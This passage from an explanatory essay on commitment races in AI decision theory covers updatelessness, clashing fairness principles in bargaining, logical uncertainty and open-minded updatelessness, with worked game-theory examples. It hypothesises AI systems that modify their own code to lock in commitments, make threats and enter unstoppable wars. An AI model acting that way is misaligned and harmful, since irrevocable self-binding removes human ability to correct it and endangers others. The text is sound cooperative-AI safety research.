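An obvious objection is that agents clever enough to bind themselves would foresee such disasters and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may have to choose before they are clever enough to do this. An agent has a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but also to influence others who may already be learning about it. The second motive leads it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Even an AI system wiser than its makers might then make mistakes they had not thought of.

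He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or let it grow. Both do well if they let it grow for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does. In the standard game theory solution, the first player takes the larger part immediately, while the pot is still small.

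Suppose, for illustration, that two agents who both think carefully arrive at compatible commitments, worth 5 to each. If one commits in haste while the other is still thinking, the hasty agent gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both are hasty, their commitments clash half the time and they get nothing. Otherwise they get 5 each, so the average is 2.5. Each agent then does better by hurrying whatever the other does, since 8 is more than 5 and 2.5 is more than 2, and this is true even if it foresees all these outcomes. Thinking carefully is the better response to a hasty opponent only if hasty commitments clash more than 60 per cent of the time.

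### Two ideas of fairness

Kokotajlo gives an example in which both sides mean only to defend themselves. Two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) think for a little while about game theory and commitment races. Each then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the other more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

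Both solutions are rules for dividing the benefits of an agreement. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines them for a bargaining problem, which consists of the set of possible agreements and the payoff each side gets if talks fail. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

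To see how they can conflict, let *x* be Alice's gain and *y* Bob's. Suppose *x* can be at most 10, *x* + 2*y* can be at most 20, and both get 0 if talks fail. The agreements in which neither can gain more without the other gaining less then form the segment of the line *x* + 2*y* = 20 from (0, 10) to (10, 5).

On this line, *y* is (20 − *x*)/2, so the product of the gains is *x*(20 − *x*)/2. This reaches its maximum of 50 at *x* = 10, so the Nash solution is (10, 5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice and Bob the same fraction of the most each could gain. That maximum is 10 for both, so their gains must be equal, which means 3*x* = 20 and the solution is (6.67, 6.67).

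Suppose Alice has committed to the Nash solution and Bob to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so she claims 10 and he claims 6.67. Both claims can't be met, because 10 + 2 × 6.67 is about 23.3 and the limit is 20. Each sees the other's claim as bullying and refuses, so both get nothing, even before they start to punish each other. Alice could have had 6.67 by accepting Bob's idea of fairness, and Bob could have had 5 by accepting hers.

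If Alice and Bob had held each other's views, there would have been no conflict, because Alice would have claimed 6.67 and Bob 5, with something left over. The disagreement is dangerous only when each agent holds the view that favours that agent. That seems more likely than it would be by chance if agents choose their principles partly by what they expect to gain from them.

More careful thought would not necessarily have led Alice and Bob to the same solution. The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unused, treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike, does not depend on the scale used to measure each side's utility, and stays the same if agreements it did not select become impossible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops the last condition and instead requires monotonicity, which means roughly that a side should not lose when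 the possibilities expand in its favour.

The two solutions differ here because Alice's gain is limited to 10. Without the limit, she could gain as much as 20, and both solutions would be (10, 5). The limit rules out only agreements that neither solution had selected, so a follower of Nash sees no reason to change the division. A follower of Kalai and Smorodinsky reduces Alice's share to 6.67 because the most she could gain has been halved. Both positions are reasonable, so it is dangerous to build either one permanently into an agent that may meet an agent with the other.

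Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this kind of conflict more generally in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They call a game symmetric if, for any pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the same pair swapped. In such a game, every impartial principle of fairness recommends the same thing, such as a fair coin toss for the better outcome. In their example of an asymmetric game, two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing if they choose differently. Meeting at the Bach concert is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, while meeting at the Stravinsky concert is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky is best for whoever is worse off, and a coin toss between the two concerts gives the highest product of average payoffs.

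Stastny and colleagues also ran experiments with learning programs that played such games repeatedly. Programs designed to cooperate failed to do so when they followed different principles of fairness. In the concert game, greed cannot explain the failure, because neither player can gain by choosing differently from the other.

### Why people seldom fight over commitments

Threats, surrender to threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that they would be rare among AI systems. People cannot bind themselves at will, but an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems may be so hard to retaliate against that they have little to fear from making threats. Reputation may restrain them less than it restrains people, because a single threat can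 be more devastating and because they may not expect to live among other powerful agents who prey on weakness. People do sometimes make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority governs them, and Kokotajlo wants AI systems to do better.

His point about credibility still has support. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The agenda suggests that an AI system might make its commitments credible by handing a negotiation to a subagent bound by instructions that others can audit. It sees benefits in credible commitments, since an agent could promise to cooperate only with those who have made the same promise, but warns that several parties could use them to lock in incompatible demands.

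*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided €12. A proposer offered a division, which a responder could accept or reject. After a rejection, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, the responder could first announce a binding minimum that she would accept. A responder who cared only about money should have demanded €10, because the proposer would then get €2 whether or not they agreed. Most responders set their minimum at about half of the €12 or a little more.

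When both players could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to half. The ability to commit made agreement easier. After some practice, pairs in both versions lost almost nothing to deadlock, while pairs without commitments kept losing money through rejected offers.

These results support the objection for people, but the participants seem to have shared a convention that other agents may lack. They could also have fairly divided the €12 by splitting only what they gained by agreeing. The proposer was sure of €2 in any case, so this would have given the proposer €7 and the other player €5. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the behaviour they observed. Someone who reciprocates responds to how the other player has behaved, which Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore. The experiment also involved small sums, and nobody had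 to decide how long to think before committing.

A further objection is that an AI system foolish enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other bad arguments for acting in a hurry, and would be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. An agent can lose heavily in a race without being generally gullible, since the payoffs in the example above made haste the correct choice.

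### How large the problem might be

Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". He thought the stakes were high enough that the problem deserved far more thought than people had given it, though he did not think disastrous commitments were the default outcome. In a note added in September 2020, he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. He still concluded only that it might be a big problem, especially if acausal trade turned out to be real.

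If the commitment races problem is real, an AI system could come into conflict with agents it will never meet. Kokotajlo feared that a system with good values might get into so many conflicts with agents holding other values that people would wish they had built one with worthless aims instead. He would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter even more than giving AI systems the right values.

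## What a policy should depend on: observations, calculations and rivals' commitments

An agent that settles on a policy early can still respond to what it learns later, because the policy can include an instruction such as "dare if Bob swerves, and swerve if Bob dares". Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, argued in February 2024 that such instructions let the agent fit its action to the situation, but that anyone who foresees the response can exploit it.

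Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, can illustrate both effects. Suppose Alice is choosing between a responsive policy, which is the instruction just quoted, and a fixed policy of daring whatever Bob does. Bob may be a calculating driver, who works out Alice's policy and then does what is best for him, or a stubborn one, who always dares. Alice's payoffs are these:

| | Calculating Bob | Stubborn Bob |
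|---|---|---|
| Responsive policy | −1 | −1 |
| Fixed policy | 0 | −10 |

The calculating Bob dares if Alice's policy is responsive, because he knows that she will swerve, and he swerves if her policy is fixed. If Alice thinks that Bob is stubborn with probability *s*, her expected payoff is −10*s* from the fixed policy and −1 from the responsive one, so the fixed policy is better when *s* is below 0.1.

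Alice has to take *s* from her prior. If she waits to see whether Bob dares and then does what is best, she is following the responsive policy. She would do better still by daring against a calculating Bob and swerving for a stubborn one, if she could tell them apart. But Bob would then gain by making himself stubborn before they met.

Soto argues that she can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterward which information to use, because the same problem applies to that decision. If the decision depends on what she has learned, Bob can influence it in the same way as before. If it doesn't, she has a fixed policy and the information makes no difference. She can still respond to some kinds of information and not others, and Soto points out that there are infinitely many such compromises. They don't form a single scale, because two agents may each respond only to facts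 that the other ignores.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Alice can also learn about Bob by calculating what his program will do, and the result of a calculation is a mathematical fact. To isolate this kind of learning, decision theorists use a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega consults a digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. The agent can choose the digit's position at random before hearing the rules, so it knows Omega has not picked a digit to its own advantage.

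An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. A logically updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before the calculation and keeps to that policy afterward, so it pays the $100 even after working out that the digit is odd. This is stranger than paying after a coin toss, which could have landed heads, because the agent is paying for the sake of a case that is mathematically impossible.

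Refusing to learn the digit would keep the agent out of this awkward position, but the digit might be useful for something else. Soto notes that an agent with enough foresight could avoid the problem and still use the digit. If it knew that its only other use for the digit would be answering a quiz show question, it could commit to calculating the digit when the host asks and forgetting it straight afterward. An agent that knew only Omega would ever exploit its knowledge could commit to paying Omega, then calculate the digit at once. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or what a piece of mathematics will be useful for.

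### How long to calculate before settling

An updateless agent has to do some calculation, because finding the best policy is itself a calculation. An agent with unlimited computing power would know every digit of pi from the start, so it would have no logical uncertainty to preserve. An agent with limited computing power has to choose how long to calculate before it settles on a policy.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposed a way to do this using a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The inductor works like a market in which simpler programs bet on the statements, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. These become more accurate the longer the inductor runs. Demski's agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the results of a much longer run. If the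 brief run is too short to reveal the digit, the agent chooses to pay Omega.

The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent. The agent can then calculate the prediction before it picks a box. If it treats that prediction as settled, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. Demski's agent instead chooses its policy in a brief run, before it knows the prediction. The predictor has time to reproduce that run and respond to the policy, so the best policy is to take one box.

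A shorter first run lets the agent pay Omega even when the payment depends on digits that are easier to calculate, but it also means that cruder beliefs determine the policy. Demski had no principled way to set the length and called the method a dirty trick. A reader suggested using an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one, but someone would still have to set the length of the even shorter run. The same reader pointed out that the two possible mistakes have different consequences, since an agent that stops too early may give up control to beings that do not exist, while one that stops too late may miss chances to cooperate.

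In a problem called Troll Bridge, no length for the first run seems to work. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. According to a proof that Demski sketched but had not checked in detail, the agent eventually concludes that crossing is always a bad idea, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment. Shortening the first run delays this but does not prevent it.

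Scott Garrabrant explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why calculations are harder to handle than observations. In the simple models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent already knows all of mathematics and learns only by observing. It never becomes more capable, so it can choose a response to every possible observation in advance, and its later self only has to look up the right one. An agent that also learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't list a response to every theorem, so it has to delegate to a later self it doesn't understand, much as people would with an AI system more capable than they are. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT.

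Soto and Demski built their own model, which used logical inductors to include mathematical learning. It still left open what exactly the agent should update on, and Soto came to think this gap comes from the problem itself rather than a defect in the model.

### Garrabrant's failed construction

Garrabrant tried to build a logically updateless agent out of universal inductors and published a report that the attempt had failed. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems while it runs. It spreads its probability over infinite strings of zeros and ones, which represent ways the facts might turn out, and it can condition on theorems later.

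One part of the agent proves theorems, and the other chooses a policy, which assigns one of two actions to each possible output of the theorem-prover. The second part values a policy by averaging utility over all the strings in which the agent follows it, weighted by the inductor's probabilities. The agent then applies the best policy to the theorems it has proved. This is UDT1.1 with theorems in place of observations, and it looks as though the agent would pay Omega.

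The agent refuses to pay, even before it has looked at any theorems, because the inductor's probabilities already favor the true digits of pi. A short program can print the digits of pi forever. A string that matches pi for a trillion digits and then differs takes a longer program to print, so the inductor gives it much less probability. After seeing the start of the string, a powerful inductor therefore predicts the later digits well, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic. If it gives a probability of 0.999 to the digit being odd, a policy of paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90.

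Garrabrant thought the problem was that a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which mathematical theory one is in, while the case with pi requires uncertainty about the output of a calculation. He came to see updatelessness about theories as mostly a distraction from updatelessness about calculations.

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the LessWrong user Diffractor took the same behaviour as a reason to doubt the goal. If such an agent is nearly sure that the digit is odd, it refuses to pay, so it doesn't lose money for the sake of an impossible world. If it is nearly sure that the digit is even, it adopts a policy of paying, which costs it almost nothing because Omega will not ask, and it collects the reward.

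This works only if Omega imagines the digit to be odd without changing the agent's knowledge of the real digit. Diffractor argued that there is no clean way to imagine this. The inductor contains programs that calculate pi by every efficient method, including methods nobody has invented yet. To change the digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega altered only the most obvious calculations, the reward would depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the digit is really even. An agent that calculates pi by an obscure method that Omega overlooks would still believe the digit is even in the altered world, agree to pay, and get the $10,000. An agent with the same abilities that used a standard method would believe the altered digit, refuse, and get nothing.

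Diffractor drew from this the practical rule that an agent should update on everything the predictor holds fixed, and then choose its policy. In his example, Omega pays $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided the agent would have handed over $1 had it been 0. The agent may first look at another bit, the clue, which matches that bit 75 per cent of the time. If the clue is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a policy of always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. A policy of paying only when the clue is 1 is worth $1.25 in that case and nothing otherwise, or $0.625 on average, so the agent should look. If the clue also changes in the case Omega imagines, this reasoning no longer holds, and the agent should choose its policy before looking.

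The rule also gives some guidance about rivals. Alice loses nothing by responding to the weather, because her policy doesn't affect it. But if Bob chose his commitment by working out her policy, then her policy does affect what he commits to, and agents in a commitment race have reason not to respond to information of that kind.

### Whether information can harm an updateless agent

Soto had illustrated updatelessness with an agent that is scared to learn anything beyond its prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this was not updatelessness as he understood it. He holds that an updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant of anything unless another agent would punish it merely for having learned something. Yudkowsky thinks the punishing agent would lose by doing so. Agents that update, by contrast, do have reason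 to fear information, because it can turn them against their earlier plans.

Soto accepted the correction that a well-built updateless agent decides in advance whether to let its actions depend on new information, rather than avoiding the information. But he held that his problem survives, because the agent can get this decision wrong. The two claims are compatible because Yudkowsky's guarantee concerns expected utility under the agent's own prior. By that standard, access to new information can't make the agent's best policy worse, since the agent can always ignore it. The guarantee does not cover how well the policy performs if the prior is mistaken. In the example above, if Alice thinks that one Bob in twenty is stubborn, she is right to choose the fixed policy, but if half of them actually are, she will crash half the time.

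One commenter took Yudkowsky's point further and argued that an agent can't be properly updateless if it hurries to commit for fear of what it might learn about its rival, because it already expects to mishandle that information. In the commenter's view, a properly updateless agent could always do what it would have done without the information, so it should never end up in a commitment race.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), had already answered a similar claim. Suppose two updateless agents each refuse to let their demands depend on what they learn of the other's. Neither needs to hurry, but they are now playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each gains by daring if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and their priors may not agree. If both swerving is worth −0.5 to each driver, the calculation is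 the same as in the earlier race, and each dares if it puts the other's chance of daring below 1/19. Two agents that both start with this belief will crash, even though neither hurried.

Another commenter questioned whether either agent can go first at all, since each runs a fixed algorithm and only discovers what its decision was always going to be when it calculates it. Soto agreed that the outputs are already mathematically settled. But neither agent knows them while it is deliberating, and it may believe that its choice makes a certain response more likely, for instance because the other is simulating it. Such beliefs can also affect how an agent thinks. If it expects its rival to notice being simulated and become aggressive, it may decide to stop thinking and commit, and so go first in the sense of having thought less.

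The commenter who thought that updateless agents would not race also suggested what Alice should do if she learns that Bob has committed to daring. She should dare often enough that Bob would have done better to cooperate. Suppose they could have cooperated by tossing a coin for who dares, which is worth −0.5 to each on average. If Alice dares with probability *r*, Bob's expected payoff is −10*r*, which is worse than the coin toss when *r* is above 0.05. At *r* = 0.05, her own expected payoff is −1.45, compared with −1 if she swerved. The policy lowers her payoff only slightly and removes Bob's incentive to commit to daring, provided he takes it into account before he commits.

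Soto shares the intuition that always giving way is a mistake, but he doubts that this policy solves the problem. Bob may have committed without considering Alice's policy, for the same reason that she refuses to be swayed by his. Or his policy may be to punish anyone whose idea of a fair outcome differs too much from his. Whether Alice should accept the extra risk depends, again, on her prior about agents like Bob.

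Yudkowsky expects superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, to be clever enough to avoid such waste. Soto thinks this expectation confuses two kinds of task. As a system improves at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human, who stays the same, but not to beat a copy of itself. Coordination may be more like playing against a copy, since more capable agents are better both at securing agreements and at getting a larger share for themselves. Their ability to secure agreements might grow faster, but Soto thinks that assumption needs its own argument. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would coordinate easily and stay out of commitment races.

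Competition might eliminate agents that commit too boldly. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximize their expected wealth and stake everything on a favourable bet. Gamblers who use the Kelly criterion, a rule that limits each stake to a share of their wealth, tend to survive longer, and agents that update might survive longer for a similar reason. But exploiters might take most of what the updating agents have, and Soto leaves open which effect would be larger.

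### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Several of these difficulties disappear if an agent is updateless about observations only. Such an agent pays Omega when the outcome depends on a coin toss, but not when it depends on a digit of pi. A commenter on Soto's post defended this as the natural place to draw the line. The agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it would not cut its deliberation short to win a race. It can still cooperate in the versions of Newcomb's problem that are common in practice. It does badly when a predictor exploits its uncertainty about mathematics, but the commenter thought such cases would be rare. The commenter also thought the agent could deal with some of them by committing in advance or by building another agent to act for it.

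Soto's first objection was that no sharp line separates calculations from observations. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths divide cleanly into those that hold by meaning alone and those that depend on the world. The commenter did not see this as a difficulty for a machine, because its designer can specify which inputs come from outside and which results the machine computed itself. Someone else added that unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about calculations but not about the world. Soto granted, for the sake of argument, that all the agents that matter would draw the line in the same place.

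Even an agreed line between observations and calculations can give odd results in a commitment race. If Alice watches Bob lock his steering wheel, she has made an observation, so she keeps to the policy she chose beforehand, which may be to drive straight. If she has a copy of his program and calculates that it will lock the wheel whatever she does, she updates on the result and swerves. Bob's commitment is the same in both cases, but he has reason to make sure she learns of it by calculation.

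This is close to Soto's other objection, which he found more worrying. Even if Alice updates on calculations, Bob may not. If others know that she gives way to any commitment she can calculate, they gain by making such commitments before they have thought much about her. The compromise is safe if all the agents refrain from doing this. Soto could imagine superintelligences agreeing to refrain, but he did not think it very likely, because they might start from very different priors and commit before they had learned enough to agree.

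He also doubted that the agent could patch the weakness with an additional commitment, because it would have to choose that commitment before it had thought much about anything and might choose badly. Soto expected mathematical muggings to be rare, but thought that bargaining could have the same structure. The commenter asked for a realistic example of bargaining in which logical updatelessness helps, and accepted in any case that the compromise gives up some value. How much depends on the stakes. In the Chicken example, an agent that always gives way loses 1 per encounter, and one that wrongly stands firm loses 10, so the compromise suits an agent that would rather be exploited than crash. It is a poor choice when giving way means losing nearly everything.

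Soto thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe because of how agents happen to think and what they happen to want. Diffractor has unpublished algorithmic results that point in a similar direction. As Soto reports them, updateless policies are not especially hard to compute and do well in the long run, but only if there is not too much information that harms an agent who learns it.

### Why skill at other problems may not carry over

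Highly intelligent agents may still fail to solve this problem. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems, which people tend to lump together as cooperation. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on which outcome they want and need only a way to reach it. Two players of a prisoner's dilemma can do so by submitting programs that cooperate if the other player's program is identical and defect otherwise. Even causal decision theorists can submit such programs, because each program reads the other, which is an ordinary causal process. In a bargaining problem, both agents prefer several outcomes to conflict, but they want different ones. Better technology helps with collective action problems, but the obstacle in a bargaining problem is the other agent, which may have improved just as much.

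DiGiovanni argues that the usual reason agents converge on good methods, that some work better than others, is weak in bargaining, where a method works well only against certain opponents. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in will learn different habits from one that has mostly met opponents who resist, even if both learn well. Agents that share a decision theory could still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence about each other they find most informative, and what shortcuts they take in their calculations. In any case, they may have to bargain over high stakes long before they reach their full capabilities.

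A popular proposal is that each agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni agrees that this would avoid conflict if nearly everyone did it with the same idea of fairness. Otherwise the proposal relies on others to adjust to the agent's policy, while the agent refuses to adjust to theirs. An agent that makes a large demand can reason in the same way and expect the fair agent to adjust.

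In the comments, a reader suggested that an agent might look at its opponent's program, see that it rejects large demands, and reduce its own demand. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a large demand can hope its opponents will reduce theirs in the same way. He also thinks updatelessness may be hard to make credible. Updating is best in most situations, so others may not believe that an agent will refrain from it when it matters.

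DiGiovanni grants that an agent could avoid some foolish commitments through *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which lets it change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating. It could then take account of a principle of fairness that it had failed to consider. It would still have an incentive to keep its demand independent of the other agent's. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are too weak to justify neglecting the problem, since skill at other tasks does not imply skill at avoiding such conflict.

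### Whether any simple rule is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2019 post set out the problem of commitment races, later suggested in a comment that the search for a better decision theory might be misdirected. He wrote that there may be no simple algorithm in the family of CDT, EDT and the versions of UDT that does well among many different agents that learn about one another and modify themselves over a long period. He thought the most capable tenth of humans, or even nine tenths of humans, might outperform the best such algorithm, though he hoped he was wrong.

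He therefore proposed comparing these theories with less tidy procedures. One would be to imagine a wise and virtuous person with their remaining faults removed, working in a secure simulated environment with any tools they need. This person could use a formal decision theory only where it helped. Another would be an agent that maximizes expected utility but refuses any action it classifies as letting itself be exploited. The classifier would have to withstand opponents who search for cases it misses, without rejecting so many good bargains that it does more harm than good.

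A critic replied that an agent can easily make itself impossible to exploit by never giving in, but that this does not make it safe, because its opponents may have adopted the same kind of rule and regard its demands as exploitation. Kokotajlo agreed. He said that nobody can exploit a rock, but that others may still harm an agent that never gives in, without benefiting themselves, because they committed to doing so before they knew whom they would face.

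He also suggested that agents could control the order in which they think about things. An agent might keep calculating but avoid thinking in detail about what particular rivals have committed to until it has found a good way to bargain. It could then improve its judgement with less risk of learning something that weakens its position. Delaying in this way is a partial commitment, and the agent would have to make it early, while it still knows little about which lines of thought are dangerous.

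Kokotajlo expected AI systems to handle these situations better than people do, and he pointed out that human societies mostly function even though people handle them badly. Another commenter doubted that AI systems would have this advantage if they learn from people or defer to them. People give in to bluffs, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo conceded that systems that defer to people would do only about as well as those people. He thought that if AI does lead to a terrible conflict, there is a good chance it will happen this way.

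## What to do on discovering a possibility the policy left out

A policy covers every observation an agent might receive, but the agent chose it by weighing only the possibilities it had thought of. Commitment races encourage agents to settle on a policy early, when they are likely to have missed some. Alice might commit to always daring without considering that some drivers dare whatever she does. If the idea occurs to her later, she has to decide whether the commitment still stands. Philosophers call this kind of discovery "awareness growth".

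### Why awareness growth is not updating

Updating moves probability among possibilities the agent already recognises. In an example from Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, someone guessing his friend Jan's politics gives a probability of 3/12 to her being a liberal, 2/12 to her being a centrist and 7/12 to her being a conservative. If he learns that she is not a conservative, he divides the other two probabilities by their sum and gets 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose instead that he learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist. The rule for updating works only on probabilities he already has, and he has none for Jan being a leftist. His three probabilities also add up to 1, so he cannot give the new possibility a positive probability without lowering at least one of them.

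Never having thought of a possibility is different from giving it a prior probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that an agent that gives an event probability zero is certain it won't happen and would bet everything it owns against it. An agent that has never thought of the event has no opinion about the bet.

Being updateless therefore doesn't settle what Alice should do, because the prior she uses to judge policies covers too few possibilities. She could have reserved some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which might have made her slower to commit. But she would still need a way to judge her commitment once she thought of a specific possibility.

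### Chicken against a predictor

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin worked through a case of this kind in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2023). Alice plays Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, against a predictor. The predictor works out her policy perfectly and does what is best for itself, and Alice sees its move before she makes her own.

This predictor behaves like the calculating Bob from the earlier example, so Alice's best policy is to always dare. But if she ever saw the predictor dare, swerving would be the better action.

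Now suppose there is, besides this normal type, a crazy type that dares whatever Alice's policy is, as the stubborn Bob did. It could be rational, since it might prefer crashing. Let *p*(*C*) be the prior probability that Alice has met this type. As before, always daring is worth −10*p*(*C*) and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so swerving is better when *p*(*C*) exceeds 1/10.

But suppose Alice has only ever thought of the normal type of predictor. She settles on always daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. In the model, the surprise makes her think of the crazy type, though a real agent might think of something else, such as that her senses are deceiving her. So her full policy has to include what she does after the predictor dares and she knows of both types, and the normal predictor can foresee that action too.

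### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, so Alice dares. This keeps the agent consistent over time, but it does badly if its prior left out something important. And if Alice discovers a rule that forbids the action her plan requires, she needs another way to choose, such as following the closest plan the rule permits.

An open-minded agent revises its prior instead. It asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had known of every possibility it knows of now. It then follows whichever policy is best under this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. Alice is still updateless if she does this, because she asks how likely a crazy predictor was before the game, not how likely one is now that she has seen a dare. If she decides that *p*(*C*) should have been 0.05, she keeps daring,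 since −0.5 is better than −1, but if she decides on 0.2, she swerves.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin also define a cautious kind of open-mindedness. This agent follows the revised prior unless doing so would let others exploit it, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before the discovery. With a revised *p*(*C*) of 0.2, the three agents compare as follows:

| Alice's approach | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Average by the revised prior |
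|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded, best by the revised prior | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, never exploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |

### Exploiting an open mind

The open-minded Alice gets −1 against the normal predictor because it foresees that if it dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve, and so it dares. The same predictor would have swerved against the closed-minded Alice, because she would have dared.

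*Open-Minded Updatelessness* calls an agent exploitable in this sense if there can be an adversary that does best by making the agent aware of something, after which the policies the agent finds best do worse against that adversary than its earlier policies would have done. Alice fits this definition whenever her revised *p*(*C*) is above 1/10. Swerving is then the best policy by her revised prior, but it lets the normal predictor exploit her. Her only other action is to dare, which is not the best policy by that prior, so she can't both follow her best policy and avoid exploitation.

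The three researchers prefer optimality. With a revised *p*(*C*) of 0.2, Alice expects to meet the normal type four times in five. By swerving, she loses 1 against the normal type and saves 9 against the crazy type, for an average loss of 0.8 and an average gain of 1.8. If she had known of both types from the start and had the same prior, she would also have swerved, and the normal predictor would still have dared against her. Open-mindedness therefore leaves her no more exploitable than full awareness would have. An agent that refuses to be exploited has to accept a policy that it now considers worse.

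The conflict is less severe if Alice can randomize, which the model leaves out. Suppose the predictor can foresee only the probability that she will dare. If she dares slightly more than one time in ten after seeing a dare, the normal predictor expects to lose more than 1 by daring, so it swerves. Alice then gets 0 against the normal type and about −1.9 against the crazy type, an average of −1.9*p*(*C*). This beats always swerving after a dare if *p*(*C*) is below about 0.53. Above that, always swerving is best again, and the normal predictor can still exploit her.

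Macé, Clifton and Kollin are more concerned about bargainers whose ideas of fairness the agent has never considered than about drivers who want to crash. In the earlier example, Alice committed to the Nash bargaining solution and Bob to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Alice had never heard of Bob's principle, a closed-minded commitment would keep her in the conflict even after she understood his reasons. If she were open-minded, she could ask what she would have demanded had she known that such bargainers exist. But Bob would then have a motive to tell her about his principle even if he didn't sincerely hold it.

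### Whether there is a prior to go back to

Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that revising the prior in this way avoids commitment races, because agents can influence one another's revised priors by behaving in ways nobody had thought of. An agent might therefore adopt a strange commitment early, expecting others to discover it, revise their priors and give way. He compared this to ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten someone known to yield to threats.

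Defenders of the proposal replied that such a manoeuvre can only make an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know before choosing. They also pointed out that open-mindedness removes one reason to commit early, because an agent that later thinks of new possibilities can still follow the policy it should have chosen. This answers part of the objection. Alice doesn't yield to every new threat, since she keeps daring if she thinks a crazy predictor was improbable from the start. But the defence depends on her judging that probability without being swayed by the dare she has just seen. If she puts *p*(*C*) at 0.9 because of the dare, she has updated on it.

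Kokotajlo was also suspicious of the reconstructed prior. It is supposed to leave out everything the agent has observed but keep everything it has worked out, which requires drawing the disputed line between observations and calculations. The problem is worse in mathematics, where an agent may first think of a statement at the same moment that it finds a proof. To be updateless about the proof, the agent would need the probability it should have given the statement beforehand, and nobody has a satisfactory method for assigning such probabilities. Any theory that is updateless about calculations has this problem, not only open-mindedness.

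### Reverse Bayesianism and its limits

The best-known rule for revising probabilities after awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate it with a cinema that will show either a French or a German film. Someone thinks German twice as likely as French, and has considered only thrillers and comedies. If she then realizes that the film could be a drama, under the rule she should still think German twice as likely.

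The rule barely helps Alice. She had considered only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio between types to preserve. If she had assigned probability 0.8 to the normal type and 0.2 to a timid one, the rule would require her to keep the normal type four times as likely as the timid one. She could do this with a *p*(*C*) of 0.01 or 0.9, but her decision depends on whether *p*(*C*) is above or below 0.1.

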